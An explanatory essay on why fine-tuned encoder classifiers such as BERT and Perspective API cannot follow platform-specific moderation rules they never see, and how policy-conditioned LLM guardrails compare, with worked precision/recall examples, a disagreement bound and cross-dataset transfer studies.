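# Why fine-tuned encoder classifiers fail to follow custom content-moderation rules, and how LLM guardrails compare

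## Moderation rules and the two kinds of automated moderator

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform keeps, labels, hides or removes. Platforms do this under a written policy on what users may post, and each clause of the policy, such as "no spoilers in titles", is a rule. Large platforms receive more posts than their staff can review, so software does much of the sorting, and it comes in two main kinds. An encoder classifier is a fairly small language model that engineers train on labelled examples to score a text for a fixed set of labels, such as "insult" or "threat". Its input is normally only the post. An LLM guardrail is a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, used to judge whether a text breaks a rule. Many guardrails take the rule as input along with the post.

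Suppose a player writes, "You can see through walls on this map if you swap the texture file before the match loads." A general discussion forum has no rule against this and leaves it up. A forum for players of that game bans cheating tips and takes it down. On a third forum, where people who build anti-cheat software compare notes, moderators welcome the post as a useful report. The wording is the same on all three forums and contains no insult, slur or threat, so a model trained to find abusive language is unlikely to score it highly on any of them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a guardrail for custom policies, gives posts about cheating as an example of what a forum might want to classify, along with fake reviews on a shopping site.

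### How long a policy is

Most real policies are much longer than a line about cheating. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted the words in four policies while building a benchmark of Bluesky posts. They separated the descriptions of the labels (what to look for) from the rationale (why) and the enforcement details (how to decide).

| Platform | Total words | Enforcement details | Rationale | Label descriptions |
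|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |

Four-fifths of Meta's policy is detail that specifies how far each prohibition extends and what the exceptions are. The Bluesky total includes rules from Hive, a vendor whose software automatically assigns some of Bluesky's labels. The researchers used these in place of the rules Bluesky's human moderators follow, which Bluesky does not publish. Bluesky's policy is the shortest of the four, but it still contains 177 separate rules.

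### How an encoder classifier scores a post

The standard design comes from BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front of them. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller version of BERT). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in that version, and each layer recomputes every vector using all the others, both before and after it in the text. In the cheating tip, the vector for "walls" then also reflects "see through" before it and "map" after it. The part of the model that turns text into this numerical representation is called the encoder.

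After the last layer, the vector of the classification token stands for the whole text. Call it *C*, with *H* numbers in it. A final layer holds a grid of weights *W* with one row for each of *K* labels, and multiplying the two gives one raw number per label. BERT's classification layer converts these into probabilities that add up to one:

scores = softmax(*CW*ᵀ)

Toxicity classifiers are encoder classifiers that score text for rude, hateful or abusive language. They often score each label separately from 0 to 1, so one comment can score high for both "insult" and "threat".

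To turn scores into decisions, the platform picks a threshold and flags every post that scores at or above it. Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a tutorial for the company's toxicity-scoring service, shows a comment that receives 0.9 out of 1.0. A site would flag that comment with a threshold of 0.8 but not with one of 0.95. Operators can use the threshold to control how strict the software is about toxicity, but no threshold can turn a toxicity score into a score for cheating tips.

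The weights come from two rounds of training. In pre-training, the developers hide 15% of the tokens in a large body of text and train the model to fill them in from the surrounding words. BERT's text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 3.3 billion words in total. This teaches the model general English but not what a platform forbids. In the second round, fine-tuning, people label a set of posts, and a training program runs each post through the model and compares the scores with the human label. The program then slightly adjusts all the model's parameters, about 110 million in the smaller BERT, to shrink the difference. The only new part is the grid *W*, which has 1,536 numbers for two labels.

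Fine-tuning takes little computing time. Devlin and colleagues report that any result in their paper can be reproduced from the pre-trained model in an hour or less on a single cloud processor. Labelling the examples takes more work. According to OpenAI, developers of traditional safety classifiers curate thousands of examples by hand under a policy written beforehand, but "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy", so it learns the policy only through the labels people assigned. If the game forum adds its rule on cheating next month, it will have to label new posts and retrain the classifier before the classifier can enforce the rule.

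### How an LLM guardrail applies a policy

An LLM takes text as input and continues it one token at a time. To use one as a moderator, the operator puts the policy and the post into the same input and asks for a verdict. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy goes into the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the post goes into the user message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the open-source safety organisation ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few short examples of borderline cases. The game forum might define a cheat as any change to the game's files that gives a player an advantage, and list private bug reports to the developers as allowed.

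The model first generates reasoning about how the policy applies to the post, then gives a verdict. The verdict can be a single character, 1 for a violation and 0 for none, or a short record that names the rule and adds a sentence of justification. Because the model processes the policy and the post together, the verdict can depend on both, and an operator can change a rule by editing the policy text. An experiment is needed to check whether the verdict then changes as it should.

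*AdaGuard* (2026), which describes another guardrail of this type, formally defines the input as a text *x* and an ordered list of policies *P* = (*p*₁, …, *p*_K). For each pair (*x*, *p*_k), the guardrail must return either "compliance" or "violation". In BERT, *K* is the number of labels, which fine-tuning builds into the weights, whereas in *AdaGuard* it is the number of policies supplied with a request, and both the number and the contents can change from one request to the next. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail that handles images as well as text, applies the same idea to the output by allowing the model to return only the categories that the current policy activates.

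Pasting in a platform's whole rulebook is still risky. The OpenAI guide reports reasonable output with policies of around 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens works best. Meta's 26,298 words are well over 10,000 tokens, since each English word takes at least one token. The guide therefore advises operators to compress a long policy category by category. It also warns that judging one text under several policies at once slightly reduces accuracy.

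Fixed-taxonomy guardrails, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are LLMs fine-tuned to apply a preset list of harm categories instead of the operator's policy. Policy-adaptive guardrails, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are trained to apply whatever policy the operator supplies with the text. Operators can also use a prompted general model, an ordinary LLM with no moderation training and the policy written into its prompt.

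### Precision, recall and the cost of false flags

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 20 break a rule. A model flags 67 posts, 18 correctly and 49 incorrectly.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rule: 18 out of 67, or 27%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags: 18 out of 20, or 90%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

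which here comes to 0.41. An ordinary average would give 0.58. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot earn a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. Plain accuracy, the share of all posts judged correctly, is a poor guide in this situation. The model above scores 95%, and a model that never flagged anything would score 98%.

Precision is low because so few posts break the rule. The model wrongly flags only 49 of the 980 innocent posts, or 5%. With the same error rates on a test set where 500 of the 1,000 posts break the rule, it would catch 450 and wrongly flag 25, giving a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. This is one reason why a high score on a balanced test set is a poor guide to performance on a live platform. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of a random sample of Bluesky posts to be unsafe, so the first example is much closer to what a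 moderator sees.

For each false flag, either a staff member must review and clear the post, or a user loses a post that broke no rule. On a platform with a million posts a day, the model in the example would produce 49,000 false flags daily, against 18,000 correct ones. A higher threshold would reduce the false flags, but the model would usually miss more of the posts that do break the rule.

### From word lists to written policies

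Early automated moderation mostly searched for bad words, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). A word list is easy to understand and edit, but it cannot distinguish a threat from a quotation of one, and misspelled words often get past it.

Google and its unit Jigsaw opened Perspective API to the public on February 23, 2017, after trials on four websites, according to Fortune (2017). An API lets one program call another, so a newspaper could send in a comment and get back a score. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, the model had learned from hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers, and it scored new comments by their similarity to the ones people had called toxic. At the time, moderators at The New York Times were reviewing about 11,000 comments a day by hand,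 and the paper could open only around a tenth of its articles to comments. Google also hoped to offer models for off-topic and unsubstantial comments, and it would have defined each of those concepts itself.

Perspective API defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists six other attributes, including insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer model that, much like the design above, has a scoring layer on top of an encoder, but works on raw bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary. The researchers fine-tuned it on 38 million records. It handled misspellings better and covered many more languages, but its main output was still a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

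Jigsaw's page *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that more than 1,000 partners have used Perspective, almost two billion times a day. It also distinguishes Perspective from tools that help managers "enforce specific policies". This is a fair defence, because Jigsaw built Perspective to predict how a comment would come across to other people in a conversation. A site that used it to enforce its own rules was using it for a different purpose.

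Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, and that customers will get no direct help moving to a replacement. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Other companies had meanwhile gone beyond toxicity with services that sort content into a preset range of categories chosen by the vendor. Examples are OpenAI's Moderation API and Hive, which assigns six of the nine main labels on Bluesky, including those for nudity, graphic media and self-harm. Fixed-taxonomy guardrails such as Llama Guard also used preset categories, but classified content with an LLM. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and that lets operators supply their own policy. OpenAI had already been using an internal version, and valued being able to update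 a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

The largest platforms are now moving the same way. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) identifies these systems as LLM-based. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, expects them to bring fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, but worries about bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes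 than humans and found 10 percent more violations. Those figures compare the new systems with human reviewers, not with the trained classifiers that Meta already had.

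## The formal argument: a classifier that never sees the rule

An encoder classifier is a function *f*(*x*) of the post's text *x* alone, and it outputs 1 for a violation and 0 for none. A guardrail that also receives the rule is a function *f*(*x*, *p*), where *p* is the rule or the whole policy. Once trained, the classifier gives the same text the same verdict on every forum. The tip about seeing through walls is allowed on the anti-cheat forum but not on the players' forum, so either verdict is wrong on one of them.

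Researchers who build guardrails now often define moderation as a function of both the content and the policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, defines it as estimating the probability that content *C* violates policy *P*. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the acceptability of an image as a relation between the image and the policy in force. Its benchmark has 265 images, and for 262 of them the right answer is "block" under some policies and "pass" under others. A classifier that sees only the image gives the same answer under every policy, so it will be wrong about each of those 262 images under at least one policy.

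### The disagreement bound

Take two rules, A and B, and apply both to the same collection of posts. Let *D* be the share of posts that break one rule but not the other. On each of these posts *f*(*x*) gives one verdict, which is right under one rule and wrong under the other. On the remaining posts it can be right under both. Adding up the error rates gives

error under A + error under B ≥ *D*,

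so the average of the two is at least *D*/2. A bigger model or more training data cannot lower this floor. Nor can guessing: a classifier that flags a disputed post with probability *q* is wrong under one rule with probability *q* and under the other with probability 1 − *q*, which still adds up to one.

Learning theorists call this the triangle inequality for classification error. *Maximizing Conditional Independence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) uses it to study models trained on one kind of data and applied to another, and notes that no classifier can do well on both kinds if even the best one has a large combined error.

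Suppose that out of 1,000 posts, 150 break rule A, 90 break rule B, and 60 break both. Then 90 posts break only A and 30 break only B. The rules disagree on 120 posts, or 12%, and the average error is at least 6%.

A perfect classifier for A flags all 150 posts that break A. Under B, 60 of those flags are correct, so its precision is 40%. It finds 60 of the 90 posts that break B, so its recall is 67% and its F1 is 0.50. Its accuracy under B is 88%, lower than the 91% that a classifier that flagged nothing would score.

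Compromises between the two rules do no better on average error:

| Posts the classifier flags | Errors under A | Errors under B | Average error | F1 under A | F1 under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 150 that break A | 0 | 120 | 6% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The 90 that break B | 120 | 0 | 6% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Only the 60 that break both | 90 | 30 | 6% | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| All 180 that break either | 30 | 90 | 6% | 0.91 | 0.67 |

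All four classifiers are as good as *f*(*x*) can be and differ only in which customers get the errors. If a vendor has nine equally large customers using rule A and one using rule B, the classifier with the fewest errors overall is the one that follows A perfectly. Its error rate averages 1.2% across all ten customers, but is 12% for the customer using B.

More varied training text would not help that customer. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) bounds a model's error on new data by the sum of three terms: its error on the old data, the difference between the old and new text, and the difference between the old and new ways of labelling it. When a forum changes a rule and its users keep writing as before, only the third term grows.

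*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger example, from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. Moderators sorted 50,000 posts into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. The researchers then added four exemptions to the policy, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not the posts themselves. *D* is therefore 20%, so a model that receives only the post must be wrong at least 10% of the time on average over the two policies. An LLM that the researchers fine-tuned for the task averaged 77% precision under the original policy and 65% after the change, and its recall fell almost as far. They designed the revision to simulate a policy change, so the 20% is weak evidence of how many labels a typical revision would change.

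### What moving the threshold can repair

Changing the threshold adds or removes flags in order of score. It can therefore reproduce a new rule exactly only if every post that breaks the rule scores higher than every post that does not.

This can work when one rule is a stricter version of the other. If one forum bans all insults and another bans only vicious ones, both can use a score that rises with how vicious the insult is, and the first forum can set a lower threshold.

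In the example with 1,000 posts, changing the threshold cannot work. Suppose the classifier for A scores all 150 posts that break A above the other 850. The 30 posts that break only B therefore score below the 90 that break only A. Any threshold low enough to catch all 30 also flags the 90, so precision under B would be at most 50%. Raising the threshold could lift F1 under B from 0.50 to 0.80 if the 60 posts that break both rules happened to score highest, but training for A would not make them do so.

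A rule against spoilers is even harder. "The sister is the killer, and the letter in chapter two gives it away" is polite, so a good toxicity classifier should score it close to zero, along with most other posts on a book forum. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag much of the forum, including every rude review, with or without spoilers.

Scores for several categories give an operator more control. OpenAI's current moderation guide lists 13 categories of harm, each with its own score, and an operator can set a different threshold for each. None of them covers spoilers or cheating in games. The vendor also sets the boundaries between categories. Under OpenAI's definitions, hateful content about a group without protected status (the guide's example is chess players) counts as harassment. A chess site that wanted to ban hatred of chess players but allow other harassment would have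 no score that separates the two.

Raising a classifier's threshold can't always implement an exemption, even one that only loosens a policy. All four exemptions in the Xiaohongshu study move posts to a lower risk level, and one of them covers factual discussion of a specific individual that does not generalise to men or women as a group. A heated post about one ex-husband and an equally heated post about husbands in general could have the same score, so a higher threshold would release both or neither.

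In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds under favourable conditions. They sorted prompts to chatbots into five levels of severity and defined strict, moderate and loose policies by where the cut-off fell, so the policies differed only in strictness. They tuned a separate threshold for each policy, but the F1 of the guardrail Qwen3Guard still fell from 0.83 under the strict policy to 0.67 under the loose one.

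Some of that fall comes from the test itself. Half of the items were violations under the strict policy but only a quarter were under the loose one, and a smaller share of violations tends to lower F1. On the same test, the researchers' own model, trained to score severity from 0 to 100, fell only from 0.84 to 0.78. When they trained the same base model on only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, its average F1 across the three policies was 0.64, against 0.82 for the full version. Those labels don't show which violations are worse, so training on them does little to make a model rank violations correctly. All of these models are LLMs, but an encoder classifier trained on yes-or-no labels would have the same problem.

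### Training a new classifier for each rule

A platform can get around the bound by training one classifier for A and another for B, then using whichever matches the rule in force. Together, the two classifiers amount to an *f*(*x*, *p*) that works for two values of *p*. This may be enough for a platform with a few stable rules, but every new or revised rule requires another round of labelling, training and calibration.

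Labelling is the slow part of building a traditional classifier. OpenAI describes such a classifier as inferring the policy from labelled examples, so those examples must cover everything the policy forbids or exempts. If the game forum's training set contains no private bug reports, the classifier cannot learn that the forum allows them. A policy as long as Meta's would need examples for many exceptions.

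Liu and colleagues describe this process at Meta. Policy staff first label a few hundred posts to set the standard. They then typically spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who go on to produce a few hundred labels a week. Labels often need several rounds of correction, each adding several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold. Four years earlier, Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) also gave a timescale of several months, for "thousands, if not millions" of examples per new type of content.

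Violations are also hard to find. If 2.7% of posts are unsafe, as was found on Bluesky, reviewers would have to read about 11,000 random posts to collect 300 unsafe ones, and many more to collect 300 violations of a single rule. Searching for likely violations is quicker, but it mainly finds the kinds that reviewers have already thought of.

When a platform revises a rule, most of the old labels may still be right, but someone has to find the wrong ones. Lu and colleagues had 20 experienced moderators label their posts in five rounds. A second check covered a random tenth of each round, and the moderators redid the work unless agreement exceeded 95%.

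Retraining itself takes little time, as the hour or less for BERT suggests. The new classifier then needs a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from it may not mean the same thing as a 0.8 from the old one. Engineers set the threshold on a separate batch of posts, which reviewers must also label under the new rule. Customers who train nothing may have to recalibrate too. OpenAI's moderation guide warns that custom policies built on OpenAI's scores may need recalibration as the company upgrades the underlying model.

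A new harm may have hardly any examples to label. In 2021, Meta wanted to find posts that discouraged COVID-19 vaccination through insinuation, such as "Vaccine or DNA changer?", but few labelled posts used DNA language that way. While a platform waits for enough examples, the rule goes unenforced.

Developers have found ways to shorten the process. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a continuous loop that combines real-world data, expert labels and synthetic examples aimed at particular gaps. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a method that can start without any real violations. A model takes harmless content and a description of the new policy, and writes summaries of similar content that would break it. Each original yields four to six new training examples. But the classifier learns only from the kinds of violations the model generates,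 and real users may break the rule in other ways.

Another option is to correct an existing classifier with small add-on models. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained add-ons that use a safety classifier's internal state to estimate when its verdict conflicts with the operator's policy, and then reverse that verdict. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had let through. The add-ons have only a few thousand parameters for each type of verdict, but they learn the operator's policy from labelled examples. In these experiments, the labels came from an LLM that applied the written policy. As in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, an LLM has to process the rule so that the classifier can work without it.

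Lu and colleagues avoid retraining. Their system compares each new post with a library of labelled precedents and sets its risk level by a vote among the closest matches. To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected precedents. Average precision was 83% after the revision, down from 85%, but this took a library of 40,000 labelled posts. Under the original policy, cutting the library to 1,000 posts reduced F1 from 0.84 to 0.64. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an LLM supplied with retrieved examples can begin enforcing against a new pattern of violation within days.

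### Where the argument stops

The bound depends only on *D*. If two platforms' rules on violent threats disagree on one post in 200, the error floor is 0.25%, and a shared classifier could serve both very well. How often real rules disagree has to be measured.

The bound applies to any classifier that receives only the post, including a very large LLM or a human moderator who has never been told which forum the post came from. It does not apply to an encoder that receives the rule along with the post. An encoder that receives the forum's name partly escapes the bound, since it can learn a different boundary for each forum in its training data, but the name would not help with a forum it had never encountered or a rule adopted last week. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) write in *CoPE* that older moderation tools "cannot accommodate new policies at all without retraining". This is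 true of classifiers that take only the post as input, which is how developers have usually built them.

Supplying the rule removes the bound but does not guarantee a better result. A guardrail that gives the same verdict whatever rule it receives is still an *f*(*x*) with a longer input, and the bound still applies in full. Song and colleagues scored models on whether they changed their verdict on an image when the policy called for it. Out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and the guardrail Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, although both were given the policy. In the Xiaohongshu study, an LLM given the revised policy in its prompt, with no examples, averaged 46% precision, well below the fine-tuned model's 65% after its fall.

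## Transfer experiments: toxicity classifiers outside their training data

The disagreement bound applies even to a classifier that has learned its training rule perfectly. Real toxicity classifiers learn from a limited set of posts, often from a single site, and can do much worse on posts from elsewhere. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Researchers measure its effect by training a classifier on one labelled dataset and testing it on another. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2021 and used models that are small by today's standards.

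### BERT on four Twitter datasets

In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) fine-tuned BERT separately on four collections of English tweets. The collections were Waseem and Hovy (labelled for racism and sexism), Davidson (hate speech and offensive language), Founta (hateful, abusive, spam and normal) and OLID (offensive language). The first three are named after their creators. The researchers merged all the labels into two, abusive and benign, and kept a fifth of each collection for testing. They scored the results in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and benign tweets.

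| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Scores in the table are best compared within a column, where the test tweets are the same. On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the classifier trained on that dataset scored 0.88, and the best classifier trained on another dataset scored 0.69. On the Founta tweets, two of the three classifiers trained on other datasets came within 0.02 of the one trained on Founta. The worst result came from the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy and tested on Davidson. Its accuracy was 56%, while flagging every tweet would have been 77% accurate, because 77% of the Davidson tweets are abusive.

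Gaps in the training data partly explain these results. Twitter had removed many of the Waseem and Hovy tweets by the time the researchers downloaded them, leaving only 17 racist ones, so the classifier trained on that dataset learned little besides sexism. OLID contains little sexism. A search of its 14,100 tweets with a list of sexist terms found only 55. The classifier trained on OLID flagged 97% of the tweets that Founta's annotators had called abusive, but it missed 57% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy.

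Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, ran a similar experiment on six datasets with FastText, a simpler and faster text classifier. Training on the Waseem and Hovy dataset gave an F1 of 0.81 on that dataset and between 0.53 and 0.62 on others. But a change of platform can leave F1 almost unchanged, since a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on the Founta tweets, against 0.87 for one trained on those tweets.

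The two teams disagree about which training data transfers best. Swamy and colleagues favoured datasets with a large share of abusive posts. In Wiegand and colleagues' experiment, the two datasets with the smallest shares did best, which the researchers attributed to near-random sampling. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a review of this literature, reports that later work could not confirm that the share of abusive posts matters. It also reports that BERT and related models tended to transfer better than other models, although FastText beat BERT on some pairs of datasets.

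Mixing training datasets seems to help. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) found that classifiers trained on a combination of datasets were more robust than those trained on the best single dataset, even when the amount of training data was the same.

Performance may drop, as in the table above, because the new posts differ in topic or style, because the new annotators used a different standard for toxicity, or because the classifier learned something other than the rule. A few experiments distinguish between these causes.

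### Football, authors and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the rule. Dataset builders create shortcuts by accident when they search for abuse. Founta's team estimates that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample would contain very little abuse. Waseem and Hovy instead searched for terms likely to appear alongside abuse, and collected many tweets about whether women should commentate on football. In their data, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" are among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse.

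Wiegand and colleagues took a classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive, so at most 25 of the 350 flags were correct. They also deleted 25 topic words, including "football", from the original data and retrained the classifier. F1 on the original dataset fell from 0.80 to 0.75, so the topic words had been raising the score there too.

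Another shortcut in the same data is to recognise who wrote a tweet. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets. They calculated that a program that recognised only the two most prolific authors of sexist and racist tweets would reach an F1 of 0.87.

They then re-examined two published systems built on LSTMs, a type of neural network that was standard before BERT. The original papers reported F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94, but in both cases information from the test tweets had leaked into training. For one system, the hateful tweets had been copied several times before the data was split, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. Once the leaks were fixed, macro-F1 fell to 0.73 and 0.80. Next, they split the data again so that no author appeared in both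 sets. F1 on the hateful tweets was then 0.24 for one system and 0.07 for the other, which caught fewer than 4% of them.

These tweets came from the same collection and the same annotators as before, so a new platform or a new definition of hate can't explain the drop. Some of it may come from unfamiliar topics, since different authors write about different things. On a separate dataset of tweets about immigrants and women, the same systems scored 0.21 and 0.22 on the hateful class, no better than one of them had scored on unfamiliar authors in the original collection.

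To fix this, the team allowed at most 250 tweets per author and class and added hateful tweets from Davidson. With half as many training examples, F1 for the hateful class on the separate dataset rose to 0.53 and 0.62. But flagging every tweet in that dataset would give an F1 of 0.59, since 42% of them are hateful. The better system had a precision of 48%, so it had mostly gone from flagging too few tweets to flagging too many.

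Classifiers can also learn to treat the names of social groups as signs of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues cite earlier work by Dixon and colleagues showing that words such as "gay", "Jew" and "woman" are disproportionately common in abusive training posts. In one of the six datasets, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts. A classifier can lower its training error by treating the word itself as evidence of abuse, which raises the score of even a polite post about a Jewish holiday. Dixon and colleagues addressed this by adding harmless posts that contain the word, but this works only for words that someone has thought to check. In another dataset, Wiegand and colleagues found that common Arabic first names, which few people would think to check, were associated with abuse.

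Dialect errors are harder to repair because the labels themselves can be wrong. Swamy and colleagues cite a finding that the Davidson annotators marked 2,161 tweets in African American Vernacular English, almost 9% of the dataset, as offensive or hateful because they contained the n-word. The writers had used the word informally or to signal that they belonged to the same group. Few of the annotators were African American, and none could see who had written a tweet. A classifier that learns to flag this usage is scored as correct on the Davidson test tweets because the same annotators labelled those too.

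*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests classifiers on cases that the researchers wrote by hand instead of drawing from an existing dataset. The researchers chose its 29 parts, each covering one kind of content, after interviews with civil society groups and a review of earlier work. Some parts contain different forms of hate, such as hate expressed with slurs or ordinary swearing. Others contain harmless text with the same vocabulary, such as reclaimed slurs or replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the test to ten languages, describes these harmless cases as unambiguously non-hateful, so a stricter definition of hate cannot explain why a classifier flags one. The original test exposed what Röttger and colleagues call critical weaknesses in fine-tuned research models and two commercial products.

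The same mistake has since turned up in filters for chatbots. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compared commercial moderation services, BERT-based classifiers and LLMs, and found that filters often rejected harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. LLMs with detailed prompts and step-by-step reasoning were more robust but much slower.

### When the labels mean different things

Swamy's and Wiegand's teams merged each dataset's labels into "abusive" and "not abusive" to compare scores. Merging gives the labels the same names but doesn't change the annotators' decisions. Yin and Zubiaga describe a study that compared the average wording of each class across datasets. In that study, what Davidson's annotators called hate speech was very different from what Waseem and Hovy's annotators called hate speech, but fairly close to the "identity hate" class in the Wikipedia comments.

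Fortuna and colleagues (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?*, tested this on a larger scale. They standardised the categories of nine public datasets and analysed 1,698 classifiers of four types, including BERT. Classifiers trained on broad categories such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better than those trained on "hate speech". Yin and Zubiaga attribute this to people disagreeing more about what counts as hate speech than about what is offensive. This is plausible, but both the texts and the labels changed in these experiments, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from definitions. The relabelled posts from Xiaohongshu are much better evidence on that point, because moderators revised the policy while the texts stayed the same.

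Cross-dataset scores are weak evidence of whether a classifier can follow rules, because none of the classifiers received the new annotators' guidelines. A low score shows that a classifier is fragile outside its training data, while a high score, such as the 0.92 from Davidson to Founta, mainly shows that the two groups of annotators flagged similar content. To test rule-following, researchers need posts paired with written rules, which Reddit's communities can supply.

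### A self-harm detector in a chatbot

In 2025, a team described what happened when a classifier of this type went into service. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, had built a self-harm detector at IBM to screen what users typed into a language model and what came back. (They use "guardrail" for any such filter. Theirs is an encoder classifier: BERT with a small convolutional network on top, which looks for patterns in neighbouring vectors.)

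The training data was 40,000 Reddit posts, with those from the SuicideWatch forum labelled as self-harm and those from the teenagers forum as harmless. The detector reached an F1 of 0.97 on posts it had not seen. The researchers then ran it on two datasets from IBM's own systems: 6,000 user submissions to a platform for improving language models, each with a context, a question and an answer, and 20,000 entries from logs of conversations with LLMs. Five people labelled every item, and the researchers kept only those on which all five agreed.

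| Test data | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Precision after retraining | Recall after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | 98% | 96% | 1.8% | 96% | 97% |
| Submissions: context | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 38% | 100% |
| Submissions: question | 3% | 13% | 0.6% | 30% | 100% |
| Submissions: answer | 13% | 63% | 1.2% | 35% | 100% |
| Conversation logs | 30% | 36% | 0.4% | 82% | 93% |

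Zhang and Ren write that false refusals make detectors like this "almost unusable" in practice. Their percentages for the logs work out to 89 real cases of self-harm among the 20,000 entries. The detector flagged 106 entries, of which 32 were real cases. For the questions in the submissions, one flag in 38 was correct.

Yet the detector wrongly flagged a smaller share of harmless texts in the logs than on Reddit. Self-harm was much rarer in the logs, where fewer than one in 200 entries were positive, compared with about half of the Reddit test posts. At its Reddit error rates, the detector would have caught about 85 of the 89 cases in the logs and wrongly flagged around 350 entries, for a precision of only 20%. This rarity would therefore have caused a false-refusal problem even if the detector had handled machine-written text as well as Reddit posts. The change to machine-written text instead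 lowered recall, from 96% to 36%.

One of the researchers' two hypotheses about the cause was that machine-written text differs from human writing. To test it, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the detector on the paraphrases. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged barely changed. This comes close to isolating style, since the topics and labels stayed the same, but the paraphrases sometimes dropped content. In one published example, an angry post loses its lines about being lonely and ignored, and the verdict changes from self-harm to harmless.

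The other hypothesis was that people use a chatbot for far more than the two forums cover. The detector was trained only on SuicideWatch posts and teenage small talk, which did not prepare it for programming questions. The labels were also flawed because they recorded where someone had posted. The angry post above counted as self-harm although its writer never mentions hurting themselves. The detector had learned to tell the two forums apart rather than to apply the researchers' definition of self-harm, "any deliberate behavior or intent that causes physical harm" to oneself.

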